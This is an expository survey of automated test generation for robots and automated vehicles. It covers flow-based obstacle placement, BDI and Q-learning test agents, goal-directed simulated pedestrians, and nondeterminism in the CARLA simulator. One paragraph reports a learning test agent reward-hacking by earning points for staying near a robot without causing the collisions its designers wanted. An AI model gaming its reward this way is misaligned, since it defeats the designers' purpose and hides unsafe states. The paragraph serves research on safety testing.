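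That claim depends on a rather coarse measure of freedom. If a robot starts at the end of a narrow corridor, every route uses the same first move, so $F$ cannot exceed 1 however many choices the robot has later. The penalty on blocked edges still discourages needless walls, but it doesn't measure how many choices the robot has left.

### Doors that close and a robot that stands in the way

The grid needs only static obstacles, which stay in place for the whole test. *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (2021), which presents an earlier version of the method, uses only these. But for some test objectives, no arrangement of static obstacles works. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, a Caltech thesis chapter with the longest account of the method, gives an example in which a robot leaves a laboratory to fetch a beaver from the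 corridor and bring it back. The laboratory has two doors, and the test objective is that the robot visits both. If one door stays shut throughout, the robot can only use the other, and if both stay open, it may use the same one twice.

A tester can switch a reactive obstacle on and off during the run. For example, the robot can leave through any door, and the tester closes that door before the robot returns.

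Reactive obstacles need an additional check because the robot doesn't know the test objective. Suppose the tester blocked every way to the goal until the robot had crossed some rough ground. The graph would still contain a route, since the obstacles would disappear after the crossing. But the robot would see no way to reach its goal, so it would have no reason to cross the rough ground. The program therefore checks, for each stage of progress, that the robot can still see a way to its goal with all of that stage's obstacles in place. That way may close once the robot enters the next stage.

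Testers can shut a door but can't easily make a wall appear in the middle of a floor, so the method also computes strategies for a moving test agent, such as a second robot, that can stand there instead. The agent occupies only one cell at a time and takes time to move between cells, so it may not be able to produce the blocks that the optimisation selects. To check, the program passes the list of blocks to a reactive synthesis tool, again treating the tester as the system to be constructed. The tool uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic for which synthesis takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. If no strategy for the agent exists, the program excludes that list of blocks and runs the optimisation again.

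In one maze in the thesis chapter, the test agent can only walk up the middle column or stay where it is. The first solution required it to stand in front of the robot, which left the robot with no route to the goal and no incentive to go back and look for one. As soon as the agent moved, the robot could reach the goal without visiting one of the required cells. The program rejected four solutions before it found one that the agent could carry out. In that solution, the agent eventually walks off the grid, because even standing next to the robot would block a move that the tester has no reason to block.

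### The quadruped experiments

The Caltech group tried the method in simulation and on Unitree A1 robots, commercial four-legged machines about the size of a dog. The table gives the graph size for seven experiments and the computing times that *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* reports.

| Experiment | Means of blocking | Nodes | Edges | Building the graph | Optimisation | Agent's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
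| Refuelling | static | 332 | 1,346 | 0.67 s | 0.87 s | |
| Mars exploration | static | 4,073 | 17,251 | 75.8 s | 46.6 s | |
| Beaver rescue | reactive | 15 | 39 | 0.05 s | 0.0001 s | |
| Three doors | reactive | 72 | 207 | 0.43 s | 0.0005 s | |
| Maze 1 | test agent | 196 | 604 | 1.6 s | 0.001 s | 100 s |
| Patrolling | test agent | 210 | 831 | 0.46 s | 6.1 s | 16.1 s |
| Maze 2 | test agent | 80 | 252 | 0.22 s | 0.03 s | 7.2 s |

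In the refuelling experiment, the tank holds ten units of fuel and every move uses one. The test objective is to get the robot into the lower part of the grid with less than two units left. The program achieved this by blocking eight connections between cells. This arrangement would be hard to find by hand because it depends on fuel as well as position. The robot can always arrive with one unit left and refuel, so the blocked connections never force it to run out.

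In the Mars experiment, the robot is also given a rule that it must eventually drop off any rock or ice sample it picks up. The test objective includes picking up both kinds of sample and having less fuel than the robot needs to reach the goal. The test therefore makes the rule apply but does not force the robot to obey it. The best solution allowed two separate routes, but the hardware run used walls from a suboptimal solution that allowed only one.

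In the test with three doors, the objective was for the robot to jump, lie down and stand. Lights on each door showed which movements might open it. The robot stood up in front of the middle door, and the light turned red. It then jumped and stood at the first door, without success, and finally lay down at the third, which opened. *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems* (2023) described an earlier version of the method, which had produced the hardware tests for this experiment and the beaver rescue. That version treated the problem as a game between tester and robot, and its best solution did not always close every shortcut. The newer optimisation was about a thousand times faster on these two examples.

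In the patrolling experiment, a second quadruped walked up and down the centre column of the grid and kept the first robot from crossing until it had too little fuel to reach the goal directly. The first robot then refuelled and crossed without further interference.

### The objective repeats, the trace does not

Maze 2 is the clearest example of a test meeting its objective along very different routes. The robot has to reach a goal, and the test objective is that it visits two cells, I1 and I2, in either order. On the hardware, the robot took the upper path and visited I2, where the test agent blocked its way. It tried the centre, met the agent again, and then took the lower path through I1 to the goal. In a simulation with a different planner, the robot visited I1 first, and the same test strategy then directed it to I2.

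The experiments alone are weak evidence for this because they include only a handful of runs. The proof that every shortcut contains a blocked edge is stronger evidence, since it covers all planners that keep to the model. A team can therefore change its planner and rerun the test without computing a new strategy, and a pass will always mean that the robot has been through the situation.

The guarantee applies only to runs in which the robot reaches its goal. A robot that collides with a wall or gives up halfway may never have come near the test objective. Its failure does reveal a fault, because a route to the goal was available, but the fault may not be in the decision the tester wanted to examine. The hardware runs in the thesis chapter illustrate tests that a working robot passes, but they don't measure how many faulty planners such tests would catch. Bloem and colleagues made that kind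 of estimate for their satellite component by planting errors.

Two passes may also differ in difficulty. The robot that the agent blocked twice in Maze 2 had to replan more often than a robot that happens to choose a smoother order. A tester interested in replanning has to include it in the objective, because the method keeps constant only what the objective specifies.

### How large a problem the method can handle

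Placing the obstacles is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every graph unless P = NP. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. The proof turns each list into a graph with a node for each variable. Blocking the edges out of a node makes its variable true, and blocking the edges into it makes the variable false, so a fast method of placing obstacles would also solve 3-SAT fast.

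Reactive synthesis alone would not avoid the difficulty, because it would need a separate state for each of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ moves that could be blocked. It also can't count routes, and in a comparison on a small grid it returned a trivial solution that made the robot's task impossible.

In practice, the length of the specification limits the method more than the size of the grid does. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* reports trials on random grids with reactive obstacles, using 20 grids for each setting and allowing ten minutes to find at least one usable solution. When the robot had a goal and three places to visit, the solver succeeded on all the grids, up to 20 by 20 cells. When the task also included three rules of the form "after visiting this place, eventually visit that one", it succeeded on every 5-by-5 grid, 90% of the 10-by-10 grids, 15% of the 15-by-15 grids and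 none of the 20-by-20 grids. Building the graph for the largest grids took more than 14 minutes, although faster software would shorten this step.

Floras lets other teams find out where their own problems lie on this scale. Users must choose the two objectives themselves. They describe the objectives and the grid in a short file, and Floras returns a list of moves to block. *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows*, another chapter of the Caltech thesis, traces the method to a search for a small set of difficult tests. The group has not yet connected the objectives to a coverage measure that would show when the set is complete.

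### From the grid to the real floor

All the guarantees depend on an accurate model of the robot's moves. If a real robot can squeeze diagonally between two obstacles and the model has no diagonal moves, the robot has a shortcut that is missing from the model. The method also requires the robot to notice a blocked move before committing to it and, in its basic form, to be able to retrace its steps. The model leaves out speed, timing and slipping feet. Graebener and colleagues suggest leaving these to other tools, which could take the computed test and search for the exact positions and timings that make it hardest.

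Most work on the missing layers doesn't use reactive environments. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2023) covers tasks with time constraints, but each test uses one fixed setup of the environment. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) tests the complete software of an industrial quadruped by searching for simulated environments in which avoiding obstacles is difficult. This search includes the physical behaviour that the graph leaves out, but it doesn't guarantee that every successful run passes through a chosen situation. Caltech's *Layered T&E for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* aims to design tests across planning, trajectory generation and control, which operate on scales of minutes, seconds and milliseconds respectively.

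A test can also satisfy every condition and still be artificial. In the experiment with three doors, the robot correctly performed the movement that the light indicated, but the tester kept the door shut to see two more movements. Few buildings have doors that work this way. The optimisation limits how many moves the tester blocks but does not account for whether those blocks are plausible. An engineer has to decide beforehand which moves the tester may block, for example only those through doors that people really do close.

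## A handover robot and a road crossing: test agents with goals

A door has no goals, so the tester only has to decide when it closes, but people who work beside a robot want something from it and may lose patience if they don't get it. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) gave a simulated co-worker beliefs and goals, and used a learning program to find which beliefs led to useful tests. Researchers at the same university later gave simulated pedestrians the goal of stepping in front of a car.

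### Handing over a table leg

The robot, BERT2, is a humanoid torso with arms that helps a person assemble a four-legged table. The person asks for a leg by voice. The robot fetches one, holds it out and gives a signal, and the person answers with a second voice command. The robot then has a limited time to decide whether to let go. It should let go only if three sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it.

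The system under test is the robot's control program, which has 264 statements. The team checked four assertions:

1. If all three sensor readings are favourable, the robot releases the leg.
2. If any reading is unfavourable, it does not.
3. The robot does not close its hand when the person's hand is too close.
4. Its joints move at less than 0.25 radians per second.

A generator that chooses the person's actions at random rarely gets far into a handover, because a handover requires particular actions in a particular order and within time limits. Only one of the 100 tests the team generated this way met the precondition of the first assertion.

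### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The co-worker is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. The agent's beliefs are the facts it currently treats as true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. A programmer writes a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition on the beliefs and a list of actions. The agent runs in a loop, selecting plans as events occur, and may change its intentions when it gains a new belief.

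*Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) gives an example with two plans for an agent that stands in for the robot. An exclamation mark denotes a goal.

```
+!waiting : not leg <- !waiting.
+!waiting : leg <- !grabLeg.
```

The agent keeps renewing its goal of waiting until it has the belief `leg`, which means that somebody has asked for a leg. It then adopts the goal of grabbing one.

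In the handover study, the person, the sensors and the robot's code each have an agent like this. A further "meta" agent starts each run by sending the human agent a set of beliefs, for example that it wants two legs or that it is bored. These beliefs trigger plans that start an exchange of messages with the other agents. The test generator records the person's side of this exchange as an abstract test, such as "ask for a leg, wait for the signal, say you are ready, look at the leg", and then fills in details such as the angle of the head.

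The meta agent chooses from 38 beliefs. Four set the number of legs, two set whether the person gets bored, and the other 32 set the sensor readings, with eight possible combinations for each of the four legs. That gives $2^{38}$ possible sets of beliefs, or about 275 billion, and most of them produce tests that never reach a handover.

### Learning which beliefs to set

The team compared belief sets that they chose by hand, sets that they drew at random, and sets from Q-learning. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. It keeps a table of values $Q(p,b)$, each an estimate of how useful it is to add belief $b$ when the choices so far have triggered plan $p$. After each trial it updates the entry:

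$$Q(p,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(p,b) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(p',b')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $p'$ is the plan that the new belief triggers, and $b'$ ranges over the beliefs the program could add next. The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far one result moves the estimate, and $\gamma$, which the team set to 0.1, controls the weight of later rewards. The program chooses beliefs with high values more often but keeps trying others.

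The reward depended on how well the tests covered the agents' plans, of which the person had 48 and the robot 12. It was 100 points for maximum coverage, 5 or 1 for nearly maximum coverage, and −100 for poor coverage. The learning did not use the robot's real code. The method assumes that tests that cover the model's plans will also cover the code.

The table of values settled after about 300 trials, which took three hours. The learning rate shrank by 10% with each trial and was about 0.000003 after 100 trials, so the values would have settled whatever the rewards were. Their settling therefore does not by itself show that the program had found the best belief sets. Better evidence is that the tests then reached the highest code coverage any test achieved. Tests from hand-picked and random beliefs also reached it, though those from random beliefs were less varied.

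Counting how often each kind of test reached and failed the assertions gives a less flattering picture of the learning.

| Source of the tests | Tests | Reached assertion 1 | Failed it | Reached assertion 3 | Failed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs picked by hand | 138 | 91 | 1 | 138 | 12 |
| Random beliefs | 100 | 7 | 0 | 99 | 10 |
| Q-learning | 134 | 24 | 0 | 132 | 11 |
| Random actions, no BDI model | 100 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 20 |

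Only one test, from the hand-picked set, caught the robot releasing a leg too slowly. Random actions did worst on code coverage but exposed the closing hand most often, perhaps because a person who ignores the procedure is more likely to have a hand in the wrong place. The learning clearly saved labour, because nobody had to work out which of the 275 billion sets were worth trying.

### Agents compared with a model checker

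A model checker is a program that explores every behaviour of a model to decide whether a property holds. If a tester asks whether the robot can hand over four legs, the checker returns an example run in which it does, which the tester can turn into a test. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared such tests with BDI tests in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, using a slightly modified version of the same robot code and 160 tests for each method. This time they selected the BDI beliefs with handwritten constraints, so the comparison does not involve Q-learning.

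The BDI tests reached 92% of the code, the most that any test could reach, and did so sooner and more often than the tests from the model checker. Both methods covered all 14 groups of human and robot actions that the team had declared. Random actions missed three groups, all involving three or four legs. Building the BDI model took about 6 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for the model checker, which also needed 91 properties written by hand in temporal logic.

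Only the BDI tests caught the robot releasing a leg when the person was not ready, and the team concludes that these tests were the most effective at finding violations. But they caught it in only 2 of 160 tests, and the difference from the other methods, which never caught it, could easily be chance. On another requirement, that the robot decide within its time limit, the model checker's tests produced 50 failures, against 16 for the BDI tests. Those 50 failures may share one cause, so they don't show that the model checker found more faults. The saving in effort is better supported, although it rests on one person's working hours in each of two case studies.

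All three methods gave similar results on requirements in the second case study, where a home-care robot shared a flat with a small dog. A collision with the dog knocked the robot over, and it could not get up to attempt any remaining tasks, so how well the generator had planned those tasks made little difference.

### A co-worker recorded in advance

The robot's real control code runs only against a recording of the person's side of these BDI agents' exchange, not against the agents themselves. The team left adding the agents to the live simulation for future work.

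Recorded tests keep much of the convenience of scripts. Every version of the robot meets the same sequence of human actions, and the tester can read a test before running it and count the requests in it. The timing can still vary somewhat, because a recorded step can make the simulated person wait up to 60 seconds for the robot's signal, which allows for a slower robot.

A recorded person cannot choose what to do next. The simulated sensors sometimes give wrong readings, for instance when a leg wobbles in the robot's hand. If the robot then holds on to the leg, a live agent could notice and ask again, but a recorded person carries on with the next action. In the first BDI paper, only one of 138 tests ended with four legs requested and every reading favourable, which Araiza-Illan and colleagues attribute partly to sensor errors. The recording is also only as good as the model of the robot.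 Araiza-Illan and colleagues consider recordings suitable when the system and its environment stay the same, and expect robots that learn and adapt to need tests generated during the run.

### Pedestrians on a 99-metre road

Chance and colleagues took that step with a simpler system, a simulated car that drives along a straight, 99 m two-lane road with a pavement on each side. Pedestrians start at random places on the pavements and act while the car is moving.

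The car needs 12 m to stop. It will hit anyone who steps out closer than that, whatever it does, so such a test is of little use. A useful test puts the pedestrian in the next 9 m, where the car can still avoid a collision. The simulation advances in one-second steps and the car covers 9 m in each, so this zone passes over any given spot in a single step. A pedestrian who wanders about will usually not be in the car's path at that step.

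The team compared four behaviours:

- A random pedestrian stands still or moves in any of four directions at each step.
- A constrained random pedestrian walks along the pavement and crosses at a random moment.
- A proximity pedestrian walks along the pavement and crosses once the car is within 22.5 m, measured along the grid.
- Election adds a vote to the proximity rule, so that only the pedestrian closest to the car crosses.

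They ran each behaviour 1,000 times, with the same starting positions for all four. These are the results for three pedestrians.

| Behaviour | Lines of code | Runs that reached the zone | Agent computing time | Simulated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 | 42.7% | 0.09 s | 9.11 s |
| Constrained random | 82 | 56.0% | 0.08 s | 8.83 s |
| Proximity | 86 | 85.5% | 0.37 s | 6.79 s |
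| Election | 235 | 71.7% | 0.49 s | 6.59 s |

The most informative comparison is between constrained random and proximity. Both kinds of pedestrian walk along the pavement and then cross, and they differ only in how they choose when to cross. Proximity took four more lines of code and raised the hit rate from 56.0% to 85.5%. Election did worse than proximity because it gives only one pedestrian a chance. The differences shrink when there are many pedestrians on the road, since one of them is nearly always in the zone.

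Proximity pedestrians need about four times as much computing time as random ones, but they save time overall if the simulator is slow. A run that misses the zone lasts 11 seconds of simulated time. Including these misses, random pedestrians need about 24 seconds of simulated time per hit, and proximity pedestrians about 9. In a simulator that runs in real time, proximity pedestrians therefore save the tester about 15 seconds per hit, in exchange for roughly 0.3 seconds of extra computing.

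Chance (2022), in *Automated Approaches to Test Generation in Simulation-based Verification*, added a pedestrian trained by Q-learning, which reached the zone in 94.4% of runs with 1.71 seconds of computing time. Learning good starting positions also raised the hit rate of the proximity pedestrians by 10.8%.

The 2019 study also scored how naturally the pedestrians behaved. A pedestrian lost 1 point per step and 5 more for each step in the road, and gained 100 for entering the zone. The directed pedestrians scored well because they stayed on the pavement until it was time to cross. This is a weak measure of realism because it rewards pedestrians for waiting until a car is close and then walking out in front of it, which few real pedestrians do.

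### Pedestrians that learn or plan ahead

Franco-Vivo tested six types of pedestrian on a similar road in December 2025. Four were versions of those above. The fifth used Q-learning to choose its movements, and the sixth used model predictive control, a method from engineering in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. The planning pedestrian minimises this cost over a period $T$:

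$$w_1\int_0^T \lVert P(t)-C(t)\rVert\,dt \;+\; w_2\int_0^T I\big(P(t)\in R\big)\,dt \;+\; w_3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} I\big(\lVert\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i\rVert>\epsilon\big).$$

$P$ and $C$ are the positions of the pedestrian and the car, $R$ is the road, and $\theta_i$ is the pedestrian's direction at step $i$ of $N$. The function $I$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The terms are, in order, penalties for distance from the car, time on the road and changes of direction. A turn counts only if it exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$.

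The weights determine how bold the pedestrian is. In an invented example with $w_1=1$, $w_2=5$ and $w_3=2$, staying on the pavement for 3 seconds at an average of 20 m from the car costs 60. Turning once and spending those 3 seconds on the road at an average of 14 m costs $42+15+2=59$, so the pedestrian crosses. If $w_2$ rises to 6, crossing costs 62 and the pedestrian stays on the pavement. The formula uses closeness to the car as a substitute for the zone of avoidable collisions, although a pedestrian can also get too close for a useful test.

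Franco-Vivo ran 100 tests five times for each type and each number of pedestrians.

| Type | One pedestrian: hit rate | Computing time | Five pedestrians: hit rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 0.7 ms | 22.8% | 8.2 ms |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 0.7 ms | 29.8% | 7.9 ms |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 2.8 ms | 38.6% | 10.4 ms |
| Election | 11.2% | 2.8 ms | 34.0% | 10.9 ms |
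| Q-learning | 16.0% | 5.0 ms | 40.2% | 13.3 ms |
| Model predictive control | 14.1% | 10.3 ms | 37.0% | 24.6 ms |

Each figure comes from about 500 tests, so differences of two or three percentage points could be chance. The directed pedestrians outperform the random ones by well more than that, but it is uncertain whether Q-learning or model predictive control is better. With five pedestrians, the plain proximity rule does about as well as either. The hit rates are also far below those of 2019, so they depend heavily on the details of the simulation, and only comparisons within one study mean much.

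### Reaching the goal and covering situations

Franco-Vivo also measured situation coverage, the share of possible situations around the car that the tests produced. With one pedestrian, the types that were best at reaching the zone covered the fewest situations. Franco-Vivo explains that a test ends as soon as a pedestrian enters the zone, so a quick arrival leaves less time for other situations.

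Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, though. A lone Q-learning pedestrian reached the zone in only 16% of tests, so even if each of those tests had ended immediately, the total simulated time would have fallen by no more than 16%. Any drop beyond that must come from how the pedestrians behave. A pedestrian that pursues a goal tends to repeat what works. Franco-Vivo's count of different actions fits this, with the least variety in the proximity and election types and by far the most in the random type.

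With five pedestrians, the best hit rate was 1.8 times the worst, compared with 4.2 times for one pedestrian. The Q-learning and model predictive control types now covered more situations than the proximity and election types. Franco-Vivo takes this as a sign that the first two behave more realistically in both common and unusual situations.

A tester can remove part of the conflict by letting each test continue after the hit, or by comparing coverage over equal amounts of simulated time. The tester can also change the goal. The learning program in the handover study had no such conflict because it was rewarded directly for coverage. Chance and colleagues suggest adjusting the pedestrians' goals according to what the tests have already covered, so that a tenth hit in the same situation would count for less than a first hit in a new one. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification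 and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a generator that makes a similar adjustment between batches of tests, counting how often each situation has occurred and choosing the next batch to fill the gaps.

It is less clear how much a loss of situation coverage matters. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in a simple simulated car and found that tests aimed at situation coverage detected them only very slightly better than random tests. They expect a larger benefit with more mature software, whose remaining faults are presumably harder to trigger. A random pedestrian also produces many of its situations by loitering in the road, and these count as much towards the total as a narrow escape.

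### A car that never brakes

Neither crossing study recorded whether the car passed the test. Chance and colleagues' car could not have passed, because it drove straight ahead at a constant speed and never braked. Both studies also ended the test when a pedestrian entered the zone, which is just when a real car would have to respond. A high hit rate means that pedestrians reliably set up encounters, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the tests find faults.

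The constant speed also means that the 2019 study hardly tests the benefit of reacting. A tester who knows the car's starting point and speed can calculate where it will be at every second, so a script could have sent each pedestrian out at the right moment. The rise from 56.0% to 85.5% therefore shows the value of knowing where the car is. A pedestrian that watches the car does better than such a script only when the car does something the tester did not foresee. If the car slows down, for example, its stopping distance shrinks and the zone the pedestrian has to aim for moves.

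*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a real driving system, Baidu's Apollo, and monitored its distance from a pedestrian, but the pedestrian followed a script with three parameters: when it set off, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it hesitated. The pedestrian in *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior* (2022) instead adjusts its speed so that a collision occurs however the car approaches. This is useful for recreating a crash, but the car cannot pass such a test, so failing it doesn't show whether the car made bad decisions.

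### Systems that respond

In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021), Huck, Ledermann and Kröger of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested a simulated worker against robots that do respond. They planted safety flaws in a workplace with a robot arm and a transport vehicle, then had a program search for worker mistakes, such as doing steps in the wrong order, that would lead to a forceful collision. The program fixed each sequence before its run and used the results to choose what to try next. With 500 runs, the best search found 34 hazardous sequences on average, against 26.7 for random choice. With 300 runs, the two were about level, at 16.9 and 17.2, so a guided search needs enough runs to outperform random choice.

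In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) made the person react during the run. A learned agent chose the person's walking speed and turning rate at each step while a factory robot tried to avoid the person. The robot predicted the person's movement, and in some settings a laser scanner could also trigger an emergency stop. The team did not count collisions where the person walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since these are not the robot's fault.

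The better of their two learning agents caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons. But when the team sorted the collisions by direction, speed and whether the scanner had reacted, the advantage almost disappeared. Added up over nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting, the two learning agents found 62 and 61 of 78 possible types, and random movement found 59. Pursuing the goal produced many more collisions but hardly any new types, which is the same conflict as in the crossing study, this time with a robot that responds and a count of actual failures.

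The two learning agents differed only in their reward. One collected points at every step, including small amounts for being near the moving robot, so it could score well by staying close without causing a collision. Huck and colleagues warn that such reward hacking, in which an agent earns points without doing what the designer wanted, can severely hamper the search for unsafe states. The other agent received only the highest risk score of the run.

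*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) compared two pedestrian models at a zebra crossing in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's standard pedestrian walks to its destination and avoids nearby traffic only in simple ways. The other, COMMOTIONS, models how people perceive a car, decide and move, and its settings can represent different individuals. The car used either CARLA's own controller or Autoware, a complete open-source driving system.

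The standard pedestrian collided with the cars several times, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrian had no collisions in 80 runs with each controller. This does not show that the cars are safe, because a collision rate of nearly 4% could still produce no collisions in 80 runs. A pedestrian that behaves realistically can also prevent accidents that the car would have caused, and so hide faults that a careless pedestrian would expose.

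Wang and colleagues then searched for close encounters while keeping the pedestrian's behaviour human-like. For each of 100 simulated pedestrians, they looked for the starting moment that left the shortest time between one road user passing the crossing point and the other reaching it. Eight pedestrians came within 1.5 seconds of the car. They then tuned the distance at which CARLA's controller starts an emergency stop, using either these eight cases, eight random COMMOTIONS cases, or a rule-based jaywalker that may dash out, freeze or turn back. They measured every result on the same 100 human-like cases.

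| Cases used for tuning | Shortest time gap | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Eight risky human-like cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Eight random human-like cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning against the jaywalker made the car safe but overcautious, because only very early braking could pass tests with such an erratic pedestrian. The comparison somewhat favours the eight risky cases, because they were also among the 100 cases in the final measurement. Even so, when developers use the tests to adjust the car, the choice of test agent clearly affects the car's behaviour as well as the test result.

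Two other designs keep the simulated people plausible by not giving them the tester's goal. In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a program proposes a setup for the people around a robot and uses the results to improve its next proposal. During the run, an ordinary model of human movement controls the people. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian whose reward balances safety, waiting time and effort. It chooses how to move every 0.3 seconds, reacts with a human-like delay, and may abandon a crossing and step back to the kerb.

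## The CARLA simulator: when the same test gives different results

The tests described so far depend on the simulator behaving consistently. CARLA, the open-source driving simulator in which Wang and colleagues tuned their emergency braking, is often inconsistent. It runs on the Unreal Engine, software for making video games, and game developers care more about speed and smooth graphics than about identical reruns. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) measured how much CARLA's runs differ when the same test is repeated unchanged.

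### A thousand repeats at a T-junction

The team set up six scenarios at a T-junction. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed lists of waypoints 10 cm apart, so they didn't react to each other, and there was no driving system under test. The team ran each scenario 1,000 times and logged every position at intervals of 0.1 s. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the runs at each moment and reported the largest value. They also used other programs to load the computer's processor and graphics card by up to 95%, because machines that run large simulations are often busy.

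They set a tolerance of 1 cm for this kind of urban test. With a tolerance of 1 m, a tester could not tell a collision from a near miss, and harmless computational noise would exceed a tolerance of a trillionth of a metre. Faster traffic may need a different value.

| Road users | Collision | Largest deviation, all data | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | none | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
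| Two cars | car and car | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | none | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | car and pedestrian | 59 cm | under 10⁻⁹ cm |
| Two pedestrians | none | under 10⁻⁹ cm | under 10⁻⁹ cm |
| Two pedestrians | pedestrian and pedestrian | under 10⁻⁹ cm | under 10⁻⁹ cm |

In runs without a collision, the cars stayed within the tolerance until the machine's load rose above roughly 75%. When there was a collision, they exceeded the tolerance even on a lightly loaded machine, but only after the impact. In the scenario where a car hits the pedestrian after about 6 s, that car's path began to vary between runs immediately after the impact. The other car wasn't involved in the collision, but its path also began to vary about 5 s later. The team doesn't explain the delay. Because the uninvolved car was also affected, a tester can't simply discard the data of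 the road users who collided and keep the rest.

Chance and colleagues therefore advise testers to end a run at the first collision and to keep the load below 75%. These limits apply to their computer and version of CARLA, so the paper also describes how other teams can find their own. Ending at the first collision loses little if the test only checks whether the car hits somebody, but it rules out testing what the car does after an impact, such as stopping clear of the traffic.

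### Where the differences come from

A game engine repeatedly reads the inputs, advances the physics by a time step and draws the scene. Many games make each time step as long as the previous frame took to compute, so that the action runs in real time on both fast and slow machines. But the calculated motion depends on the length of the step. Suppose a car brakes from 9 m/s at 3 m/s², and the engine moves it during each step at the speed it had when the step began. With steps of 0.05 s the car stops after 13.73 m, and with steps of 0.1 s after 13.95 m. A variable step can therefore shift a car by centimetres because the computer was busy. Chance and colleagues had fixed the step at 0.05 s, so something else must have caused most of their deviations.

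The team mainly suspects thread scheduling. The engine divides its work among threads, which are streams of instructions that the operating system runs in parallel or in turns. If two threads use the same data, the result can depend on which thread reaches it first, and other programs competing for the processor can change that order. This would explain why a higher load made the runs less alike. When the team gave the simulator priority over other programs, the deviation at 75% load fell significantly, though not to the level of an otherwise idle machine. Tying the simulator to one processor core reduced the deviation by only 2%. Scheduling remains a hypothesis because the team did not trace any particular deviation to a change in thread order.

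Rounding can contribute to differences between runs, but only when something else, such as thread scheduling, changes the order in which the program adds numbers. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so the order of additions can affect the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the order stays the same, the same program on the same machine makes the same rounding error every time.

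Path-finding could be another source of variation. CARLA's pedestrians plan their routes with A\*, an algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising partial route. If the program breaks a tie between two equally promising routes differently in two runs, the pedestrian may take different paths. CARLA seems to break ties by a fixed procedure, so this should happen only if something outside the algorithm changes the order in which it stores the candidate routes. The results in the table are also evidence against this explanation, because the scenarios with only pedestrians were by far the most stable.

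Collision physics clearly matters, but only when cars are involved, since collisions between pedestrians did not affect the deviation. The team also tried the Unreal Engine's own settings for more deterministic behaviour, but none helped significantly.

### Eight millimetres become 44 centimetres

In these six scenarios a small difference has few ways to grow, because each road user follows its waypoints whatever the others do. A pedestrian who reacts to the car can make it grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian steps out at the first time step at which the car is less than 15 m away. The car drives at 9 m/s and the simulator advances in steps of 0.05 s, so the car covers 45 cm per step. In one run the car is 14.996 m away at a given step, and the pedestrian steps out. In the next run the car is 15.004 m away at the same step, so the pedestrian waits one more step, by which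 time the car is 14.554 m away. The two runs differed by only 8 mm, well within the tolerance, until the pedestrian moved, but the encounter in the second run begins with 44 cm less room.

This is unlikely for any one decision. The 15 m threshold has to fall inside a gap of 8 mm, and the car's successive positions are 450 mm apart, so the probability is about 1.8%. But a run through traffic contains many such decisions. With 50 decisions, each independent and equally sensitive, the probability that at least one goes differently is about 59%.

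The verdict can stay the same even when the encounter changes. A car that can stop within 12 m passes both runs, but one that needs 14.8 m passes the first and fails the second. Verdicts therefore change between runs mostly when the margin is narrow, and testers use reactive agents to create such situations.

The pedestrian's rule can also be written to reduce the problem. In the second run, the car passed the 15 m mark almost a full time step before the pedestrian noticed. The testbench can calculate that delay and start the pedestrian 7 cm into the road, which is how far somebody walking at 1.4 m/s would have gone in that time. This makes the two encounters nearly identical. A pedestrian who keeps adjusting their speed to the car's can have the same effect, because later adjustments correct earlier differences.

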